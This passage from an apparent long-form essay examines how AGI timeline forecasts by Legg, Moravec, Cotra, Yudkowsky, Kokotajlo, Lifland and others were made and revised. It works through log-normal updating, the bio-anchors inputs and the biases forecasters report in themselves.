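An exaflop machine performs 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, roughly as many as a brain performs in its first 32 years if it runs at Cotra's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Legg's view that such machines would be enough is therefore close to the lifetime anchor in Cotra's 2020 report, which she weighted at only 5%. This probably explains much of the gap between his date and her 2052.

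Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had tried the method before either of them. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹³ operations per second, and expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. In *Robot* (1999) he expected robots with human-like intelligence in about 2040. That is about ten years later than his 1988 date for personal computers. The usual summary is that his date slipped from 2010 to 2040 in eleven years, but part of that slip is a change of milestone, because the 2010 date was for supercomputers and the 2040 date was for working robots.

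In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg mentions a PC with two high-end graphics cards that already ran at around 10¹³ FLOP per second, about twenty years before Moravec expected a personal computer to do so, but human-level AI did not follow. *Moore's Law*, a page in a wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten, offers two explanations. Cotra could answer that Moravec counted the computation needed to run a human-level program and left out the much larger amount needed to train it. Yudkowsky thinks the mistake is more basic. The brain uses about 20 watts, but that doesn't mean an AGI must too, and he thinks Moravec had no better reason to assume that an AGI would need as much processing power as a brain.

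Yudkowsky's objection applies to Kurzweil as well. It applies less to Legg, who thought computing power would soon be plentiful and whose uncertainty was about the algorithms. But that means his date depends mainly on his guess about how long the algorithms would take to develop, and little on his hardware graph.

Even if we accept the method, it leaves forecasters a lot of freedom. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 2,000 times Moravec's. Legg's 2009 projection has supercomputers becoming 50 times faster in about eight years, and at that rate a 2,000-fold increase takes nearly 16 years. Forecasters also have to choose between supercomputers and cheap machines and decide how long the software will take. They could have used the method to defend almost any date from 2010 to 2040, and Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg between them named dates across that range.

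### What the passing years should have done to Legg's date

Each year without AGI should move a forecaster's median date later unless other news offsets it, and Legg published enough detail in 2011 for readers to calculate the size of that shift.

In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, which gives the waiting time itself a long late tail. Counting from the end of 2010, and taking each date to mean the end of that year, Legg's mode of 2025 is 15 years away and his mean of 2028 is 18. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the ratio of mean to mode is

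e^(1.5σ²) = 18 / 15 = 1.2

which gives a σ of about 0.35. The median equals the mean multiplied by e^(−σ²/2). That is 16.9 years, or late 2027.

By the end of 2023, 22% of the original probability lay in years that had already passed. The new median splits the remaining 78% in half, so it falls where the original running total reaches 61%, in September 2029. By the end of 2026, 43% lies in past years, and the median is in September 2031.

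Legg's questionnaire answers from the same year imply a bigger shift. A log-normal curve with a median of 18 years and a σ of 0.63 fits all three of his probabilities almost exactly and has a much longer tail.

| If AGI has not arrived and there is no other news | Mode 2025, mean 2028 | 10%, 50% and 90% by 2018, 2028 and 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, seen from the end of 2010 | Late 2027 | End of 2028 |
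| Median, seen from the end of 2023 | 2029 | End of 2033 |
| Median, seen from the end of 2026 | 2031 | 2036 |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2028, seen from the end of 2025 | 32% | 19% |

In December 2025 Legg told Google DeepMind that he was still at 50%. To get there from 32%, he needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, or 4.4 if he started from 19%. Cotra's August 2022 revision took a ratio of about three. Legg's unchanged date therefore implies an update of a similar size, which the passage of time had hidden.

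The exact factor depends on how much probability he gave to late dates, and his statements about that conflict. In December 2009 he put the end of his 90% range at 2036, but a log-normal curve with his mean and mode would put it at about 2041. In 2011 he gave a 10% chance to dates after 2050. If the 2009 range best reflects what he believed, he needed somewhat less good news than the first column suggests.

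In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, his October 2023 interview with Patel, Legg said that something fundamental had changed with large language models. He said developers now had a scalable way to build systems with some understanding, and he saw fairly clear ways to fix most of their remaining faults. He did not say how far this had raised his probability or how far the passing years had lowered it. He may have weighed the two effects and found that they cancelled out, or he may have repeated a familiar number.

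### Foresight, luck, stubbornness and survival

If Legg's model was sound, events should have followed it at roughly the times and for the reasons he expected. He told Patel that he had taken from Kurzweil's 1999 book the idea that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for decades. This growth would make scalable algorithms increasingly valuable, so people would probably find them. He expected that in the 2020s developers would be able to train a model on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and that this would eventually make AGI possible.

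Developers did start training models on that much data, and the models improved greatly. In an August 2024 interview, the writer Gwern treated GPT-3 (OpenAI's language model of 2020) as the decisive public evidence for the view of AI that Moravec, Legg and Kurzweil shared. But evidence that scale matters is weaker evidence for a particular date. Cotra also expected progress from scale, yet her median in 2020 was more than twenty years later than Legg's.

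Another problem is that Legg gave his account some twenty years after the event. In the December 2009 post, he based his forecast on supercomputers, neuroscience and new learning algorithms, and did not mention the quantity of training data. He may have had the argument about data in mind all along. If he added it later, he kept the date while changing its justification, which would suggest that the date did not depend much on either argument.

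At the end of 2011 Legg also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all learned rather than programmed. By the end of 2019 AI could do each of these in a rudimentary way, but no single system combined them. DeepMind's Gato came fairly close in May 2022, more than ten years after the prediction. If AGI were delayed in the same proportion, his 2028 date would become about 2034. He might reasonably answer that nobody had tried very hard to build a proto-AGI by 2019, but the prediction still didn't come true.

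A stubborn forecaster would keep his final date after an intermediate one had slipped, but he would also ignore unexpectedly good news and defend his other predictions in the same way. The evidence that Legg was stubborn in these other ways is mixed. *The Teenies*, his list of predictions for the 2010s, included a collapse of the graphics-chip business, and he softened that prediction in January 2010 after readers criticised it. He was less willing to give way on AGI. Carl Shulman, commenting on the December 2009 post, asked how Legg could put 90% on the years 2018 to 2036 when equally knowledgeable people disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed all the relevant fields and that those he had asked gave roughly similar dates, though he admitted this was quite likely a biased selection. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience who disagreed very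 strongly. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right," and said he doubted cognitive science would contribute much to AGI.

Legg also has not said what setback would move his date later, or how much later. When Patel asked what would most likely be the cause if AGI had not arrived by 2029, Legg did not know, and said that all the problems looked solvable with a number of years of research. It is therefore hard to tell whether he kept 2028 because nothing had gone badly wrong or because he would have kept it anyway.

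Luck is a more plausible explanation once Moravec is included. He, Kurzweil and Legg all extrapolated computing power but reached very different dates, and the earliest was wrong. Legg also formed his view after reading Kurzweil, so their dates count for less than two independent forecasts. If AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029, that will be one success for their shared reasoning.

The selection argument goes further because it doesn't require anyone to have been especially lucky. *AI timeline predictions*, an analysis of old forecasts, found that over a third of forecasters predicted AI in 16 to 25 years, and that recent forecasters expected about as long a wait as earlier ones whose predictions had already failed. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, likewise found that public statements from before and after 2000 gave similar distributions of predicted waits. Legg's mean was 19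 years away when he published it in 2009, which put him in the 16-to-25-year group, the largest.

Suppose 100 people had each predicted a year for AGI back in 2000, with their dates spread evenly from 2010 to 2059. By the end of 2026, 34 would have been wrong. Another six would have dates between 2027 and 2029, and they would look far-sighted if AGI now seemed close. Some people would have held those dates however AI had developed, so the dates alone aren't evidence of how well those six reasoned. They may still turn out to be right, but they deserve credit only for what sets them apart from the 34, such as correct intermediate predictions or reasons that held up.

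By that standard, Legg deserves some credit for expecting computation and data to drive progress, and less for his 2028 date. Kurzweil's emphasis on computing power also looks good, but he didn't give probabilities, so we can't check whether he responded properly to the evidence on timing.

### Why a fixed date always passes a test for drift

A test for drift checks whether a forecaster's revisions average to zero or too many of them point the same way. A forecaster who makes no revisions passes, because the average is zero and there is no run in either direction. Someone who wrote down "2029" in 1999 and never read about AI again would therefore pass, while Kokotajlo, who kept changing his mind and published most of the changes, might fail.

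The test cannot detect too little movement, the error that a fixed date is most likely to hide. Legg's distribution makes a partial check possible, because his 2011 figures imply what he should have said in 2025 if he had learned only that AGI had not arrived. It is then debatable whether the progress of those years justified a factor of two or four. Kurzweil published no distribution, so even this partial check is not possible for his forecast.

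Legg's 50% probability of AGI by the end of 2028 must also end at 0% or 100%, because by then AGI will either have arrived or not. He has reported almost no change in that number since 2011, so nearly all of the change has to come in the last three years. That could be right if the most informative evidence comes just before the deadline. But language models changed so much between 2011 and 2025 that a forecaster following them closely would probably have moved at least a few points up or down along the way.

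## Could the revisions have been foreseen from what was known in 2020 and 2021?

A forecaster who named an early date and kept it may have been lucky. To call Cotra's later revisions foreseeable, we need someone who used information available at the time to argue for an earlier date, and whose reasons held up. We also need to count the critics who thought her dates were too early, because with critics on both sides, some were bound to be right about the direction.

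Cotra's 2020 report is the best case for applying this standard because she published her inputs, so critics could say which ones they disputed. According to *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she worked on it mainly between May 2019 and July 2020, finishing about a month after OpenAI released GPT-3. Most of her published critics had at least another year of evidence.

### The inputs that proved wrong

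In a 2026 post-mortem on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared the assumptions in Cotra's report with what happened. He relied on John Crox, who in 2025 had checked a later version of the model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy against Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it had grown by a factor of about 10.7. Over five years, the expected rate gives a 600-fold increase and the measured rate gives a 140,000-fold increase.

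Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, but Cotra had assumed a factor of 1.3. She and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation. They ignored changes in how long companies train their models, a smaller error in the same direction.

The figure of 3.6 makes the report look slightly better than it should, because the trends Cotra assumed for the years after 2025 together multiply effective compute by only about 2.5 a year. Crox also used 2.5 for Davidson's original model, while the measured rate was about 12.

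Crox then put newer numbers into Davidson's model, which forecasts when AI could automate the whole economy.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation possible |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |
| Both, averaged over a central, a fast and a slow scenario | About 2030 |

Alexander credits the 2030 result to Epoch AI's growth rates, but those rates alone only bring the date to late 2034. Crox also guessed that the best models of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and on that basis he cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², a factor of 5,000. Nobody could have observed those models in 2020. A forecaster who had known the true growth rates then would still have predicted a date several years later than today's forecasts do.

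Davidson's model corrected Cotra's. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains that he added the feedback that begins when AI systems help with AI research. By Alexander's account, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Davidson published in 2023, but someone who worked on the model recalls that the basic version existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Open Philanthropy therefore had an argument for moving the median about ten years earlier within 15 months of posting Cotra's report.

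### The limit on algorithmic progress

Cotra's forecast assumed both a rate of algorithmic progress and a limit on how much algorithms could ever improve. The limit affected her median about as much as the rate did. The post-mortem does not account for the limit when it suggests that correcting the rate alone would have brought her forecast very close to current ones.

Her medium-horizon anchor had the largest weight and required a training run of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. She assumed that better algorithms would halve this requirement every two years, up to a total reduction of about a thousandfold. With her figures for spending and hardware, a developer could afford 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and that amount would grow by a factor of about 1.87 each year. The table shows roughly when the training run becomes affordable under different assumptions about algorithms.

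| Algorithmic progress | Limit | Affordable in |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves every two years (Cotra) | Thousandfold | 2043 |
| Requirement halves every two years | None | 2042 |
| Requirement falls threefold a year (measured) | Thousandfold | 2043 |
| Requirement falls threefold a year | None | 2032 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress does not change the date in this example. To move it a decade earlier, the thousandfold limit on the total saving must also be removed. Under Cotra's assumptions, algorithmic progress reaches that limit by 2040, and the developer then waits until 2043 for enough money and hardware. Faster progress reaches the limit by about 2026, but the developer still can't afford enough hardware until 2043.

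These are rough figures for one anchor, and a faster rate would still have raised the probability of early dates under the anchors that require less compute. But the medium-horizon anchor approximates the whole model fairly well. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only this anchor, which is based on the human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's estimates because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

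At the measured rate, algorithms will have improved a thousandfold by about the end of 2026. Cotra had limited the improvement for this anchor to a thousandfold by 2100. Her limits were largely guesses. A reader in 2020 could not have known the right ones either, but could have seen how much the median depended on them.

### What researchers had measured by 2020

Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models, first released between 2012 and 2019, until each matched the 2012 accuracy of AlexNet, the network that began the deep-learning boom. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a halving roughly every 16 months. They also reported that the time software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months for 21 years.

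Cotra knew of only one other systematic study, Katja Grace's from 2013, on progress in six fields. Cotra did not examine it in detail because most of it dealt with problems outside machine learning. Cotra's colleague Paul Christiano thought it implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She then assumed slower progress than her starting figure of 16 months implied. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on well-defined benchmarks, but that nobody could measure progress towards a transformative model that did not exist yet. She added that such a model might also need separate advances in language, vision and movement. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" and expected some readers to adjust the figure in the other direction.

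Her adjustment explains only part of the error. The published rate, a halving every 16 months, is a 1.7-fold improvement a year, compared with the 1.3-fold she assumed and the threefold that Epoch AI later measured. Using the published rate unchanged would have closed about three-tenths of the gap between her assumption and Epoch's measurement, on a logarithmic scale. With no limit on progress, that rate would have made the medium-horizon training run affordable in about 2039.

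The rest of the gap comes from the choice of task. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains, whereas the most advanced systems still had a lot of room to improve. Somebody could have made that argument in 2020 against Cotra's argument about benchmarks, but no study then available could have settled which mattered more.

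The report's narrow treatment of this uncertainty is harder to excuse. Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component, yet the model used a single rate and a single limit for each anchor. If she had allowed halving times from eight months to three years, with no limit, the medium-horizon date would have ranged from about 2032 to 2045. She could have included that range, which would have put more probability on early dates, without knowing that progress would be fast.

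She did show how much the result depended on her choice of inputs. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the chance of TAI by 2036 was 18% with her best-guess inputs, 2% with her conservative ones and 45% with her aggressive ones. Anyone who thought the aggressive inputs more realistic could therefore get close to even odds by 2036 from her report.

### Yudkowsky's critique and Karnofsky's reply

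The best-known criticism came in December 2021. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. A forecaster can plot the available computing power on a graph but knows very little about the other two.

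Yudkowsky thought the direction of the error was easier to predict than its size. People gain knowledge and rarely lose it, so the most efficient known way to build an AGI needs less compute over time. An estimate based on today's most efficient known method will therefore tend to be too high. Cotra's model already allowed for this by halving the compute requirement every two to three years, so the remaining dispute was whether that rate was fast enough.

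Yudkowsky tested this rate of algorithmic improvement against the past. If it were right, developers using only 2017 techniques should have been able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the computation. With 2006 techniques, they should have been able to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program for the board game Go, with 8 to 16 times as much. He found this absurd, since researchers in 2006 could not usefully train networks with more than a few layers, however much computing power they had.

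This is the essay's strongest argument that the revisions were foreseeable. GPT-2 and AlphaGo both existed when Cotra was writing, so she could have made the same check. The argument also points to the fault that later research found: algorithms improve much faster on tasks at the edge of what AI can do than on old benchmarks. But Yudkowsky did not derive a rate or a date from it, so it shows that Cotra's figure was too slow but not by how much.

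Yudkowsky's other reasons have held up less well. He suspected that the rate was an adjustable input that let the model arrive at a 30-year wait. The writer Charles Platt had joked that all AI forecasters choose that number. On that pattern, Cotra's 2022 forecast would have been about 2052, but she moved it to 2040. Yudkowsky also expected the GPT design to stop improving with scale not far beyond GPT-3, and thought developers would probably reach AGI by a route that Cotra's model did not describe. Astral Codex Ten found that, as of early 2026, no such change of method had occurred and improvement had continued to come mainly from scale.

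Alexander still gives Yudkowsky credit for arguing that AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning would pay off quickly or because researchers would find something better in the decades before then. Deep learning did pay off quickly, so the argument was sound even though Yudkowsky had expected the second possibility.

Yudkowsky also concedes a point that weakens the essay's claim about direction. He imagines Open Philanthropy objecting that an estimate can't be both worthless and predictably too late, and he accepts that there is "some justice" in this. He concludes that the biological calculation provides very little information about arrival times. He separately holds that AGI will come sooner, but he gives no distribution for that view, so readers can't check how he reached the earlier date.

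Holden Karnofsky answered later that month. He objected that Yudkowsky had treated the report as a prediction that developers would build transformative AI with current machine-learning methods. He also distinguished bounding the date from pinpointing it. On that reading, Cotra had estimated when developers could afford a brute-force method, and people might find a cheaper one first.

If the model gives something like a latest plausible date, as Karnofsky argued in its defence, the best guess should be earlier than the model's median. But Cotra's best guess was about the same as the median, because she expected obstacles outside the model to cancel out any shortcuts. Anyone who accepted Karnofsky's interpretation and doubted that the obstacles were so large had a reason in 2021 to prefer an earlier date.

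### Critics who worked through the inputs

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue, since even re-running evolution eventually becomes affordable if computation keeps getting cheaper. Moore's law turned out to matter less than this suggested. But he also pointed out that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. Astral Codex Ten agrees that he had identified the weak input, though he treated it as a reason to trust the dates less and did not argue that they should be earlier.

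Marius Hobbhahn made that argument in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (Hobbhahn, 2022), where he changed the inputs he disagreed with and reran the model.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years |
| Time for computation per dollar to double | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Computation to run the model, compared with a brain | 10 times | About 0.3 times |
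| Combined weight of genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 |

Hobbhahn thought that algorithms for language models were improving faster than those for images, and that Cotra had left out progress in the software that makes AI chips efficient. He also expected AI to start helping with the research. These reasons have held up, but his estimate of the rate of improvement, about 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year, was still only half of what Epoch AI measured. He had more or less returned to the published figure that Cotra had adjusted.

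His date also depended on cutting the estimated size of the required model about thirtyfold. He reasoned that humans learn from little data and have to save energy, so an AI trained on far more data might not need as much computation as a brain. Nobody can check this until AGI arrives, and perhaps not then. His 2036 median is therefore only partly a success for his stated reasons, because it also relied on a guess that happened to move the date in the same direction.

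Hobbhahn said he collected his disagreements before seeing which way they would move the date. Only one of them, his expectation that hardware would improve more slowly, moved it later. By December 2023 he thought he had probably been wrong about that. He had overlooked the gains from chips that calculate with less precise numbers. His overall median in 2022 was 2041, five years later than the median from his version of the model, because he allowed for wars, economic crises and things he hadn't thought of. That allowance was sensible, but it moved his median further from the one he held a year later, which was 2030 or earlier.

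Kokotajlo got to 2030 much sooner. In December 2025 he recalled that, around the time of Cotra's report, he had changed each input in her spreadsheet to the value he thought more accurate and ended up with a median of about 2030. A recollection five years later would be weak evidence on its own, but he also gave a similar date at the time. In November 2020, two months after Cotra posted the report, he stated a 50% chance of reaching the "point of no return" by 2030.

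He also explained his reasoning in a series of posts, nearly all from before ChatGPT. He argued that Cotra had put far too much probability on very large training requirements, and he worried that the requirement would fall faster than she projected, which it did. His early date didn't come from rejecting her method, since he praised the report as the best thing anyone had written on AGI dates and thought everyone should derive their forecasts from some version of it.

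Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the spreadsheet. He told Kokotajlo that if the same method can produce either 2030 or 2050, the forecaster's intuition is probably coming first and the inputs are being chosen to fit. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he admitted that it was hard to separate the two. Both can be right, since forecasters could not use the spreadsheet to decide which date to believe, but could use it to work out what an early date required them to believe about the training requirement and the rate of progress. By the end of 2021 Kokotajlo had publicly stated his views on both, and events have so far supported his view of the rate.

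### Critics who expected later dates

Many of Cotra's critics, including some with good forecasting records, argued for later dates. If most had argued for earlier ones, she could perhaps have learned something just from how many there were.

The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament are the clearest example. They predicted that the largest training run would cost $35 million by the end of 2024, $100 million by 2030 and $300 million by 2050. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $400 million training GPT-4.5, which came out in early 2025. By that estimate, spending passed the superforecasters' 2050 figure 25 years early. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was only two and a half times the estimated cost of GPT-4.5.

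Other methods also tended to give later dates. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares the biological anchors with a survey of AI experts, who gave about a 50% chance by 2060, and with a calculation based on how long other ambitious research goals have taken, which gave 8% by 2036 and 18–20% by 2100. Although the experts' median was later than Cotra's, they gave a slightly higher chance than she did by 2036, at 20–25%.

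Some readers came to think early AGI was less likely because of the report. One wrote that it had weakened the biological arguments for early dates, so they had moved their own forecast later. Some people in the same circles put a lot of probability on dates after 2100 at the time, and the report argued against that too.

A forecaster who had averaged the critics' views would have had little reason to move their AGI date earlier, and might have moved it later. To do better, they would have had to judge the arguments. They could have examined Yudkowsky's check against AlphaGo and Kokotajlo's changes to the spreadsheet without having to trust either of them. They could also have examined the superforecasters' spending figures, and by 2022 companies were already investing enough to make a $300 million ceiling for 2050 look oddly low.

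### The 2025 dispute over Open Philanthropy's beliefs

In December 2025 Yudkowsky called the late dates given in 2020 wrong, and accused Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement around it of reaching them by invalid reasoning, promoting them in public at the expense of better views, and letting them determine funding. He treated Cotra's median of 2050 as the organisation's position. He asked insiders for evidence against his charges, and said it had to show that people with earlier dates had power over money or publicity, not just that the organisation had tolerated dissent in discussion.

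One respondent said that most of Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety had been aimed at scenarios with AGI less than 30 years away, partly because staff thought those scenarios were easier to influence. The respondent conceded that this was hard to measure. If the claim is right, the published median is a poor guide to what the organisation funded. The claim does not answer the complaint about publicity, because outside readers could see the report but not how staff chose grants.

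Another respondent addressed whether the wider movement shared Cotra's dates by giving the results of a 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. Eight people, most of them well-known staff, had drawn their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, sixteen years earlier than the median of 2050 that Cotra gave in 2020.

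The exercise is good evidence that informed people already had much earlier dates for AGI, which counts against Yudkowsky's description of the Oxford group. It is weaker evidence that the revisions were foreseeable, because the curves came without published reasons and the medians were 55 years apart. The same respondents remembered two leading researchers arguing in 2017 that AGI might be five years away. Those researchers were right to emphasise scale, but AGI did not arrive in 2022.

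Cotra's defenders also objected to judging her by her median. One compared it to life expectancy: a 52-year-old American woman in 1990 could expect to live to about 2020, but an insurer who used that figure wasn't predicting that she would die that year. Cotra had given a 15% chance of TAI by 2036, and few people at the time had published a much higher figure. If TAI arrives by then, a forecaster who had said 40% would beat her by only about 1.4 bits, where one bit means having given twice the probability to what happened.

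The arithmetic supports this, but the forecasts differ more for 2030. The ratio of 40% to 15% is 2.7, so Cotra loses 1.4 bits if AGI arrives by the end of 2036 and gains half a bit if it doesn't. Her model gave about 8% by 2030, against the 50% that Kokotajlo stated in November 2020 for a somewhat different milestone. That ratio is about six, so she loses 2.6 bits to him if AGI arrives by 2030, and he loses about 0.9 bits to her if it doesn't. A factor of six would move someone from even odds between two forecasters to 86% confidence in one of them. Her loss would therefore be moderate for a single question but still large enough to matter to a funder.

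Yudkowsky's forecasts are harder to score. Astral Codex Ten notes that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on AI catastrophe by 2030, though not entirely seriously. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, he guessed that scaling it up would not produce AGI and that progress from there would take surprisingly long. One reader inferred a median of about 2029, with a wide range, from several such remarks. Yudkowsky answered that his main message to Cotra had been that nobody knew, and that he had called her dates too late only because people insisted he say whether they were too early or too late. By saying this, he gave up most of the credit for having expected AGI sooner than she did.

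The charge of invalid reasoning came up again in the discussion of Alexander's post-mortem. A reader suggested that Cotra may have started with the date, and that if she had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a reasonable-sounding answer. Alexander had become less inclined to believe this after looking closely, because Hernandez and Brown's paper was almost the only measurement available, which he thought left her little choice. The reader pointed out that Cotra's 2022 revision moved her date ten years earlier through other changes, so there was plenty else in the model she could have adjusted.

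That reply is correct about the model. It doesn't show that she used the freedom to reach a date she had already chosen, but it does show how hard the faulty input was to recognise. In August 2022 she gave seven reasons for moving her date earlier. A faster measured rate of algorithmic progress was not among them, although Yudkowsky had challenged that rate eight months before.

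## What forecasters say about why they moved late

In her August 2022 update, Cotra gave her reasons for changing the date, but she also described pressures on her judgement that had nothing to do with AI and said she didn't know what to do about them. Other forecasters have since published similar accounts. These accounts show what a forecaster noticed and was willing to admit, but they are weaker evidence of what caused a revision, because people are poor judges of their own motives and forget their reasons.

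### Cotra on pressure in both directions

Cotra thought concern for her reputation was the most important pressure slowing her revisions. The further she moved from her 2020 dates, the less reasonable readers would think she had been in 2020. She might earn the most respect by allowing that the old dates could still be right, and she suspected she was making this calculation unconsciously.

Her social circle, by contrast, pushed her toward earlier dates. Most of the people around her already had a gut feeling that AGI was near, which helped justify their decision to work on AI risk. Earlier dates also made her own career choices look better. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, although she thought nearly everyone outside her circle, including economists and machine-learning researchers, would have called them too early.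 She was less curious about those people's objections than she felt she should be. She also spent most of her time picturing worlds where AI advances quickly.

A forecaster who fears looking unreasonable will move in small steps, and if their friends all expect AGI soon, those steps will be towards earlier dates. Together, these pressures could produce a slow, one-way series of revisions even if the evidence were mixed. Steadily arriving evidence of fast progress would produce the same series, so we can't tell from Cotra's record how much the pressures mattered.

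In her acknowledgements, she thanked the researcher Carl Shulman for three of her seven reasons for earlier dates. Her circle therefore influenced her partly through specific arguments, such as that AI could speed up AI research without learning new skills efficiently. Anyone can assess those arguments on their merits. But her circle also determined which arguments she heard, and a forecaster who judges every argument fairly can still go wrong if nearly all of them come from one side.

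### Lifland's changing explanations

Lifland has explained his 2021 forecast at least twice, with different reasons. In the comments under his July 2022 *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, he said he had started from Cotra's report, added some uncertainty, and moved his date later because he expected shortages of data and training environments, along with problems nobody had thought of. In January 2026 he wrote for the AI Futures Project that he had been discounting early dates because people who go into AI and AI safety tend to expect AGI early already. Both explanations may be true, but the first suggests he was late because he misjudged AI development, and the second because he misjudged how far to trust other people.

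AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* also discounted early dates, arguing that selection probably made the predictions of AI and AGI researchers too early by roughly decades. Selection would lead people in a field to hold early dates whether or not AGI was near, so their opinions deserve little weight, but this doesn't show that their dates are wrong. A forecaster who discounts everyone with an early date will also miss good arguments, such as those Kokotajlo had by the end of 2020.

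Lifland's account of his benchmark forecasts is more useful because others can check it. In August 2021 a group led by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks, including MATH, which tests competition mathematics. By the following summer the best MATH score was 50.3%, which was even further outside Lifland's expectations than outside the crowd's. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, he called the progress very surprising and said he would think about what it meant for his AGI dates.

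In the retrospective he said he had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 drew them to language models. He also said he had paid too little attention to how quickly AI had mastered earlier language benchmarks. On one of them, SuperGLUE, AI passed human performance in about a year and a half. That record was available in 2021, so his error on the benchmarks was at least partly foreseeable.

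He found it much harder to say what the error meant for AGI. He moved his median AGI date from 2060 to 2050 based on how surprised he felt. He called this method very brittle because he had no clear model of which abilities AI still lacked. He also moved his date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. Models won gold in 2025, as Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), eight years before his revised date.

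His explanations of later revisions are less detailed. He doesn't remember exactly why he had reached 2038 by January 2024. He remembers only that he had been spending time around people with earlier dates when he moved to 2035 in the middle of that year. He had discounted such people's opinions in 2021. Moving towards them was sensible if they convinced him with good arguments, but he did not record the arguments. The 2022 account is better evidence because he wrote it soon after the surprise and listed particular errors.

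People can find it hard to report even their current views. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update first placed their dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, but after looking at the numbers more carefully, decided their dates were close to Lifland's. The commenter admitted that these views were not very stable on reflection.

### Compromising between two trends

Todd (2026) explains in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, so Todd often forecast about halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend. In August 2025, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

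Todd also misread the early part of the curve. When a low score is growing by a steady factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. Someone who treats the first rise as two percentage points will expect a score of 10% to reach only 12% at the next step. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards.

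Cotra made a similar compromise in January 2026. Her median forecast for METR's time horizon was 24 hours, between the 16 hours implied by the long-run trend and the 43 hours implied by the faster recent trend. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she started from the long-run trend and raised her estimate somewhat because the faster trend might be real.

A compromise can be reasonable when either trend might continue, but her range implies that she gave the faster trend no more than about a 40% chance. She put only a 20% chance on more than about 40 hours, and if the faster trend held, the result should have exceeded 40 hours at least half the time. It is debatable whether 40% was too low, but she could have considered that more easily in January if she had started with the probability of each trend and worked out the median from those.

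### Carlsmith on seeing what one already expected

A forecaster can also have all the information and still move late. Carlsmith argues in a 2023 essay that people often accept something in the abstract long before it feels real, then change their minds when they encounter it, even though they expected it. The essay is about the risk of an AI catastrophe, but its explanation could also apply to AGI dates.

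Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly and had no theory about why they would stop, yet part of him was surprised when he used the models of 2023. That April, researchers put 25 AI agents in a simulated town, where the agents held a Valentine's Day party. Carlsmith immediately felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. But he would have given a very high probability in advance to somebody running such an experiment, so seeing it should have changed his view little. He quotes Katja Grace's point that the Second World War was also abstract in 1935.

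He shows the mistake with invented numbers. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a future model will be frighteningly capable. From a distance, they put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which gives 18% overall. The model then arrives, is as capable as they expected, and frightens them into saying 50%. If that is how they would respond, their original figure should have been

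0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

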